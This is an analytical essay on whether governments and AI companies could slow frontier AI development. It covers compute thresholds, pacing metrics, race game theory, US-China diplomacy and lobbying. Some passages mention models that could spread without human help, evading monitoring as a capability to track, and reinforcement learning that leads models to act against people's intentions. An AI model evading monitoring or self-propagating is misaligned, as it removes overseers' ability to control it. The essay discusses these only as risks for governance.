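Koonin's picture of AI that anyone can train on rented chips will become more accurate as algorithmic progress continues. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of $F$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

Barnett cites estimates of $g$ from 3 to 60. The lowest is close to the rate Carlsmith cites, a halving about every eight months.

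| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 100-fold fall | Time for a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A 100-fold fall in the operations needed for training would bring a model that now takes $10^{26}$ down to the draft treaty's upper limit. A 10,000-fold fall would bring it down to $10^{22}$, where the treaty requires no approval. If the first truly dangerous model would take $10^{28}$ operations today, a 10,000-fold fall would also let someone train it without exceeding the upper limit. Nobody knows the real figure for that model, so it is unclear how long a threshold would stay useful.

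Frontier models already take less compute than many people assumed. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of $10^{26}$ could miss some highly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, a law that requires frontier developers to disclose safety information. Since June it has proposed lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$ for large developers, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

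*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that McCandlish was describing most of the models, so the strongest ones may well have used more compute. Even if they did, the gap between the frontier and the treaty's limit is smaller than it looked.

A regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve, but this gains little time. A tenfold cut lasts about two years if methods improve threefold a year, and about seven months if they improve 60-fold. Each cut also brings smaller clusters and a larger number of harmless projects under the rules. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

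These rates may exaggerate what small developers gain, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, one method cuts the compute for a very large run by a factor of 4 but for a small run by only 1.1. The fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ could therefore take longer than the fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{24}$, which would make the last column of the table too pessimistic.

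Governments can also slow the erosion by restricting research, which Barnett considers necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. Inspectors could track the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI and interview them regularly. This monitoring would work far less well once AI could do the research itself, so a ban would be much easier to enforce if it started before then.

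### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, published *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered nine possible obstacles, including regulation, which they thought was unlikely to block such growth. A slowdown of several years would be compatible with their conclusion, because they were asking whether regulation would prevent the growth altogether.

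Since then, the politics have become more favourable to regulation. The US government has shown that it will intervene against a leading developer, and employees and executives at the leading companies are asking for shared limits. But Erdil and Besiroglu's doubts rested partly on the enormous economic rewards from AI, which remain.

Governments are more willing to restrain AI than they were in 2023, but regulating compute has become a less reliable way to do it. A compute threshold was a reasonable substitute for a capability threshold while developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. By February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* had proposed ways to oversee AI if progress no longer came mainly from larger models. McCandlish now attributes much of the recent improvement to better methods, and expects AI to speed up the search for them.

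### Losses that governments can't undo

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. He grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Losing track of existing chips | Chip monitoring that nobody can trust |
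| New kinds of AI that need far less compute, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Losing track of new chip production | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small clusters | States refusing inspection |
| Release of such a model | Failure of limits on research | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of a model that can run and spread without human help | Society's dependence on AI and support for it | |
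| | Geopolitical changes, such as a US-China war | |

He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. A model that automates AI research might therefore qualify even if it couldn't harm anyone directly. By his account, eight of the other 14 losses could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model.

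A government can't undo that loss by ordering the company to delete the model. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different chips. Even if the company deleted every copy, Barnett writes, it might have no way to prove this to a rival government, because verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem.

Three of the four reversible losses are political. A new government can reverse earlier decisions about inspections or enforcement, but it can't make researchers forget a method. If politicians wait until the danger is obvious, a ban may have broad support but no longer be enforceable.

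Suppose governments have a 15 percent chance each year of permanently losing the ability to stop AI. The chance that they still have it after five years is $0.85^5$, or 44 percent, so conclusive proof of danger that took five years to arrive would probably come too late to use. If chip tracking and similar measures halved the yearly risk to 7.5 percent, the chance would rise to 68 percent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how governments that wait for better evidence may lose the ability to act on it.

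Barnett's grades are judgments, and some are debatable. He treats company influence as reversible, but it may not be, given Callander's argument about growing industries. He also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, for example how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early. But people could have made the same argument in any year since 2023, and it doesn't show when a ban would do more good than harm.

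The argument makes a better case for modest preparation. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing better monitoring devices, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. None of these would stop AI development. They resemble what Winter and Bullock propose, and governments could drop most of them if the danger turned out to be small. Keeping the supply chain concentrated would have a continuing downside, though, because it means denying manufacturing equipment to countries that want their own chip industries.

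### What should a slowdown measure?

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a regulator needs something else to limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure of how well models predict text (Pachocki, November 2026). Developers would agree on common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone.

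The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

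This measure picks up better methods, which a compute threshold misses. OpenAI published results for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. However, the test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

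Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

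OpenAI's history shows how large this gap can be. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. An agreement among developers in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress through 2025.

Kaplan's second concern is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

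The AI Futures Project still supports limiting pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would be good but not as good as other ways to slow AI. They worry about an overhang of pretraining methods that companies discover but don't use, so they would also restrict research into such methods. They also think a company could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher from an existing pretrained model through later training alone. If so, the limit wouldn't prevent the development that worries them most.

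Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the actual danger, but a regulator would first have to decide how to measure them and what level of each is too high.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of overall capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of warming. A rule that halves the speed of progress needs equal units, whereas a ceiling only needs a scale that puts models in the right order. If the step from 140 to 145 is much bigger than the step from 135 to 140, a limit of five points a year will allow faster progress in some years than in others.

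Some proposals rely as little as possible on measuring capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. An auditor can count the days and check which models the researchers used, but someone still has to decide which new models are significantly more capable.

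Dean and Larsen's rule limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, which falls from 66 percent to 20 percent in their illustration. The rule needs a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as capability research, since wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but would leave no compute for safety research or customers. The rule limits the resources that go into progress and lets the speed vary, so better methods would weaken it, just as they weaken a compute threshold. But an auditor watching the whole company could see the extra progress and recommend a smaller share.

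All these measures depend on information that companies have good reasons to keep secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got much closer access. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A regulator could receive the full evidence in confidence, but foreign governments would either have to trust that regulator or see the secrets themselves.

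## Would rival companies and countries keep to a slowdown?

Inspections can show each side what its rival is doing, but they can't make either side want to keep to a slowdown. People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction can turn the race into a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is easier. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Neither has a reason to abandon the stag as long as the other stays.

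### The same risks can produce either game

In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction if the country builds it first, and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world is somewhere between one the country leads and one its rival leads. Suppose both countries see things this way, each believing itself the more careful.

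Which game the rivals are in also depends on how much each would mind living in a world the other leads. Suppose a country scores a world it leads at 100 and extinction at 0. If it considers a world led by its rival as bad as extinction, that world also scores 0, and a shared world halfway between the two scores 50. Going slow together is then worth 45 (a 90 percent chance of 50), while rushing alone is worth 50 (a 50 percent chance of 100). If both rush, the value to each falls to 25, because each has only an even chance of finishing first.

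| Prisoner's dilemma | B goes slow | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | A 45, B 45 | A 0, B 50 |
| A rushes | A 50, B 0 | A 25, B 25 |

Country A gains by rushing if B goes slow (50 rather than 45) and also if B rushes (25 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 25 instead of the 45 it would get if both went slow.

If a world led by the rival instead scores 40, a shared world scores 70. The extinction risks stay the same.

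| Stag hunt | B goes slow | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | A 63, B 63 | A 16, B 50 |
| A rushes | A 50, B 16 | A 33, B 33 |

If B rushes, A should still rush. But if B goes slow, A should too, because going slow scores 63 and rushing scores 50. With Carlsmith's risk estimates, going slow is the best reply to a slow rival whenever a world led by the rival scores more than about 11. So the prisoner's dilemma returns only if a country thinks its rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

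The slowdown also has to reduce the risk enough for countries to gain by keeping to it. If going slow together carried a 30 percent risk instead of 10, it would be worth only 49, and each country would do better by rushing.

Both tables assume that only the first superintelligence matters. If both countries build one, and either could independently fail and kill everyone, the chance of surviving both is 20 percent. In the second table, rushing when the rival rushes is then worth 14, less than the 16 from staying out, so neither country should rush whatever the other does. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, but he doesn't claim that the real incentives favour slowing down without enforcement.

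### When each side's choice depends on trust

In the stag hunt, a country should go slow only if it thinks its rival is more than about 57 percent likely to do the same, so a small change in trust can decide the outcome. Carlsmith warns that a country which announces that its opponents will obviously cheat may cause them to cheat, because they then have good reason to rush.

Trust isn't enough to sustain a slowdown if one side thinks the danger is very small. A government that put the risk from its own superintelligence at 5 percent would score 95 by rushing alone, more than it could get from any outcome it shared with its rival. So it would rush, and a rival that knew this would rush too, even if it was worried about the danger.

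In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and builds a model around it, in which two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

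The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they might stop at once or race until disaster, and either outcome is stable. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will very probably do so.

A slowdown also depends on how quickly firms notice that a rival has stopped. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses profits without ending the danger, so racing forever can be stable. Faster detection makes it easier to lead by example, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Public promises such as those of January 2026 don't remove this temptation, because each executive promised to join a pause only if everyone else had joined.

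### Why competition can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, $e$, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

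The risk of disaster follows from their formulas. In this table, ability ranges from 0 to 1, so a team that drops all its precautions gains as much speed as the most able team has over the least able.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 42 percent |
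| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60 percent | 67 percent |

The risk rises with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of each other's ability. When all teams know each other's ability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity $e$, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival ($e = 1$) therefore takes only 30 percent of the possible precautions, since taking more would let the rival win. If it didn't know how close the rival was, it would have less reason to cut its precautions so far.

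These results rely on the assumption that skipping safety always makes a team faster. The teams also choose only once, so none of them can offer to slow down if the others do. The finding about information is therefore a poor argument against inspections under an agreement, where each side learns about its rivals in order to respond to what they do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources toward speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though the expected value of success is negative. A firm that stays out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This result assumes that one firm's withdrawal does little to stop the others.

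UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, in their model, if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down as well. A firm might also welcome a law that binds all firms, since it would face less pressure to keep up. When there are few firms, though, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend part of those resources on safety. That is a reason to be careful with rules that simply cut every company's compute.

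### Can a catastrophe be too large to ignore?

It seems natural that a bad enough catastrophe would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Two countries are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. Let $V$ be its value to the winner, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ the cost of a catastrophe to each country. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

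$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D$$

where $L$ is for the country that deploys first and $F$ is for the one that follows. A country wants to go first when $L$ is larger than $F$. The expected cost of catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is in both formulas and cancels out, which leaves $\pi V > I$.

If $\pi$ is 0.8, $I$ is 10 and $D$ is 100, each country will deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region but does not deter the countries. If $D$ rises to 1,000, they still deploy at 12.5, although the upper figure rises to 262.5.

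The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a country waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all. His model has no outcome in which both wait. This is equivalent to considering only the column of the stag hunt table where B rushes, and rushing is the best reply there too. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one published by the research organisation RAND in 2025, in which countries choose whether to race, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

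His model therefore describes the final stage of a race between countries that no longer expect each other to cooperate. It doesn't show that they couldn't have agreed earlier. Tan also concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of $D$. This follows if the warning changes nothing else. But if it also changed what each country expected its rival to do, it would make it possible again for both to wait, an outcome the model leaves out.

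A warning could even speed up deployment if each country thinks itself safer than the other, though they can't both be right. Suppose each puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. With a $D$ of 100, preventing the rival from going first is worth 10, which is enough to make each country want to go first however small the prize. Carlsmith's 50 and 60 percent reflect the same kind of belief.

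Tan proposes making a country that deploys uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit, and sharing the prize. In the example with a $D$ of 100, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both countries together. However, a winner with total dominance could refuse to share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring such dominance. If they are right, the loser keeps something even without a treaty, and the pressure to go first is weaker than Tan assumes.

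In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. At low risk, both firms race. At moderate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, as in the stag hunt. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable.

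A firm that pauses can lower the danger, because its rival can see the pause and also wants to avoid disaster. Secrecy weakens this effect, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so they may accept a lot of danger before they prefer to slow down. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race and by 10 percent when both keep pace with safety, the firms would earn more by both keeping pace only if racing carried a hazard above 10 percent a year. Most people would want them to slow down well before the hazard got that high, which is a reason for regulation even where firms can cooperate without it.

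### How much time does the American lead buy?

A country that is ahead can slow down until its rival catches up, without any agreement. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead." How long the United States could do this depends on how far ahead of China it is.

Recent estimates of the lead are mostly between six and 18 months. Scher and colleagues' figure of about six months is at the low end. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports Anthropic's estimate from spring 2026 that open-source models, foreign programmes and others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. That estimate isn't only about China. In May, Anthropic set a goal of securing a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which suggests it thought the lead was shorter or at least insecure. These judgments come from organisations with policies to promote. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip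 exports, and Scher's institute wants a treaty.

The American advantage in compute looks larger. Anthropic said that stricter controls could give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. But Chinese companies can trail by much less than the difference in compute implies, because they learn from American models and methods.

Let $L$ now be the lead, measured in months of American progress at full speed. If China advances at a fraction $c$ of that speed and the United States slows to a fraction $f$, China catches up after

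$$T = \frac{L}{c - f}$$

months. The table uses the two ends of Anthropic's range.

| | Six-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| China at full speed, US stops | 6 months | 18 months |
| China at full speed, US at half speed | 12 months | 36 months |
| China at three-quarters speed, US stops | 8 months | 24 months |
| China at three-quarters speed, US at half speed | 24 months | 72 months |

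If China keeps going at full speed, the United States gets no more delay from slowing down partially than from stopping. Stopping for six months and running at half speed for a year both put the frontier back by six months. But if China advances at only three-quarters speed, a stop delays the frontier by eight months and half speed delays it by a year. How long a one-sided slowdown could last therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Futures Project is right that Chinese companies depend on American progress.

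A six-month delay is short compared with what safety researchers might need. Gan's regulator could delay progress by up to a year. With a six-month limit, the regulator could keep both its promises only if safety research were at least 71 percent as productive as Gan's starting figure, compared with 57 percent under the one-year limit. A company that wanted more time could drop out of the race and work only on safety, but the companies that carried on would still create the danger.

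Once the United States has used up its lead over China, it can no longer slow down alone without falling behind, even if it discovers that the next model is more dangerous than expected. The formula leaves out this risk. Carlsmith also notes that racing to build a lead for a later slowdown may produce little lead if everyone else is racing for the same reason.

### Do states abandon agreements when they become costly?

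Koonin thinks an agreement with China wouldn't last, because states comply only when compliance requires little sacrifice. His main example is climate policy. Governments negotiated agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, but some later withdrew, quietly revised their targets, or reported compliance while their emissions kept rising. The costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on particular industries and voters, while the benefits arrive later and go to everyone, including countries that did nothing.

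Koonin finds the same pattern in arms control. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only slowed it, and worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Countries that signed the conventions on chemical and biological weapons have repeatedly broken them. Other countries have got around export controls by buying through third countries or developing the technology themselves. Koonin expects AI to be even harder to control, because the military temptation to cheat would grow as AI improved. He also argues that authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional, while democracies would comply in public view.

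The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing the terms.

This record is a good reason to doubt any agreement that relies on goodwill. It is weaker evidence against a slowdown, because slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was worth a lot even though the spread continued. The climate comparison is also imperfect. A country that keeps burning coal gets cheap energy and bears only a small part of the damage, whereas one that secretly builds a dangerous superintelligence might be among its first victims. Governments that believe this will find cheating much less attractive than in the climate case, but Koonin's comparison holds for those that don't.

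Even in the prisoner's dilemma, imperfect inspections can deter cheating. In the first table, a country gets 45 by keeping to the slowdown and 50 by cheating, but only 25 if its rival catches it early enough to start racing too. Cheating is therefore worse on average once the chance of being caught in time is above 20 percent. That threshold would be higher if a cheat could gain a decisive advantage before anyone reacted, and a government confident of staying hidden would still cheat.

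An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the rules against money laundering are a better precedent than nuclear treaties. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, sets standards for banks and governments, and those that ignore them face real consequences. The article says this changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification, because enough countries took part to make evasion costly. Koonin would presumably reply, as he does about bank supervision in general, that banks have to obey because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to a central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or release its models openly. But frontier developers depend on a few chip suppliers, so governments could similarly make access to chips conditional on compliance.

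### The case for a deal with China

The historian Niall Ferguson, Koonin's colleague at the Hoover Institution, recommends détente in the same rivalry, meaning an easing of tension based on AI arms control. The two countries have most of the world's advanced AI, and he wants them to use that position to keep models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers agreed in the 1960s to limit the spread of the bomb.

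Ferguson bases his case on self-interest too. He thinks a long American lead would be dangerous for both countries. While its own systems were weaker, China might fear a crippling cyberattack and act first. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and Ferguson thinks China could try to take control of them without an invasion, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. The United States has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, so it can hardly afford an uncontrolled arms race.

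He admits that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had caught up with the United States. He believes China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But Chinese leaders could follow the Soviet example and refuse a slowdown while they are behind. An agreement would need to offer them more than safety from an American attack.

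The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. This would give China time to build up demand at home and the United States time to fix its energy supply, and companies in both countries could spend less on construction. Large data centres are easy to see from space, so the limit would be simpler to check than most. However, it would not slow progress that comes from better methods, and if it covered only new data centres, the United States would keep its advantage in existing chips.

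Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give another reason to try. They think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke a race that might otherwise not happen. The United States would then risk losing, starting a war, or leaving both countries with AI that neither could control. If they are right about China, American policy could affect which column of the stag hunt table the United States ends up in.

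### Where the two governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. At their September 2026 summit, they promised closer cooperation on AI and announced a hotline for AI incidents, modelled on the ones for nuclear crises. The hotline might stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and regular contact could build some trust, but the hotline doesn't limit what either country may develop.

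China's global action plan for AI, published in 2025, calls for international cooperation on both developing and regulating the technology, so China could follow the plan and still keep developing AI. President Trump has been more openly competitive. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. In the stag hunt, a rival who believed him would have good reason to rush.

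Amodei said in a post on 6 December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a verifiable global pause that included China (reported in International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", especially of sustaining it for long, but still thought it worth trying.

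He considers a looser global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies. Export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) would slow China enough to make this feasible. He also expects China to hold AI back somewhat because it threatens the Communist Party's political control. The two sides might then negotiate limited measures, such as incident hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses.

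In terms of the formula above, Amodei wants to lower $c$ so that the United States can lower $f$. This needs much less trust than a pause, since China doesn't have to promise anything. But Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. Controls that did work could make a later agreement harder, because China would have more reason to think that the United States wanted to win the race and was slowing down only while it could stay ahead.

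## Who gains and who loses from a slowdown, and who can block it?

A government can keep a promise to slow AI down only if it can get the rule past its own legislature, courts and voters. In the United States, the companies that would lose money from a slowdown are few and rich, while the people it might protect number in the hundreds of millions. Economists have studied such contests for decades and have often expected the smaller group to win.

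### Three theories about who gets the rules they want

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act in their own interest, even when every member would gain. If a campaign succeeds, people who did nothing benefit as much as those who paid for it, so each person would rather leave the work to others. Let $V$ be what the whole group would gain, $F$ one member's share of that gain, and $C$ the cost of the campaign. A member has reason to pay for the campaign alone if

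$$FV > C$$

Suppose that blocking a rule is worth $10 billion to five companies and that a campaign to block it costs $50 million. Each company would gain $2 billion, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. If the rule itself is worth $10 billion to roughly 260 million American adults, each of them gains about $38, which is hardly enough to justify spending an evening at a public meeting.

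George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and gives politicians votes and money in return. People now call this regulatory capture. A regulator can do things for companies that they can't do alone, such as keep out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new airline onto the main routes since its creation in 1938.

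Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule can win support from both moral campaigners and people who profit from it. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists argue for the ban in public, so the bootleggers don't have to. The Baptists may still be right about drinking, so the bootleggers' support doesn't show that the ban is a bad idea.

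### What each group has at stake

A slowdown limited to frontier research would affect these groups differently from a halt to all AI construction.

| Group | Possible loss from slower frontier research | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Sales of stronger models | Lower research costs and less pressure from rivals |
| Investors and chipmakers | Growth in demand for chips | Less risk of building too much |
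| The military | Stronger systems, unless it gets an exemption | Time to test systems before relying on them |
| Users | Better models | Safer models |
| Workers | Better tools | Time to adjust |
| Communities near data centres | Tax revenue and construction jobs | Less demand for local power and water |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that AI drives roughly 40 percent of the stock market and that a record one-third of US wealth is in those shares. Anything that frightens AI investors will therefore also hurt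 many people's retirement savings.

The size of the loss depends on the rule. If companies can still use their chips to serve customers, their data centres keep earning money. Nvidia, which gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres, stands to lose more from a limit on construction than from a limit on research.

The military wants AI for intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous weapons, planning and logistics, according to Koonin. It would probably ask for an exemption from any slowdown, which would give AI companies a strong reason to describe their research as military. The military and AI companies already have close ties. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

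More than a billion people use AI, and a frontier slowdown would let them keep the models they have. Because existing AI would stay in use, a slowdown might do less for workers than they hope. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about job losses, including his own. Slower research on the strongest general-purpose models would not stop a haulage company from buying self-driving trucks that already work.

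### Do AI's benefits create too many opponents?

Koonin thinks sustained restraint on AI is "probably unsustainable", even without foreign rivals, because AI is too useful. Nuclear weapons have one main use, so most countries could give them up without voters noticing much loss. AI already helps people find drugs, read medical scans, forecast the weather and write software, so opponents of restraint would include oncologists, farmers, programmers and teachers. He doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely.

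Olson's theory gives some reason to doubt this. The people Koonin lists are numerous and scattered, and most of them would lose only improvements they have never seen. A patient whom a later model would have helped to cure cannot know that. An oncologist who can keep using today's models may regret the slowdown without doing anything about it. The companies and their investors can organise much more easily.

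Koonin's argument is stronger against a ban lasting decades than against a delay of a year or two. If another country kept developing AI during a long ban and its hospitals began offering treatments that Americans couldn't get, the loss would become visible.

The European Union is a useful comparison because it has few frontier developers of its own. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect start-ups such as France's Mistral. Blocking a law of this kind takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. These three represent well over 40 percent, so they needed only one ally. The final law kept the binding duties, in a weaker form than the European Parliament had wanted, and they took effect in August 2025.

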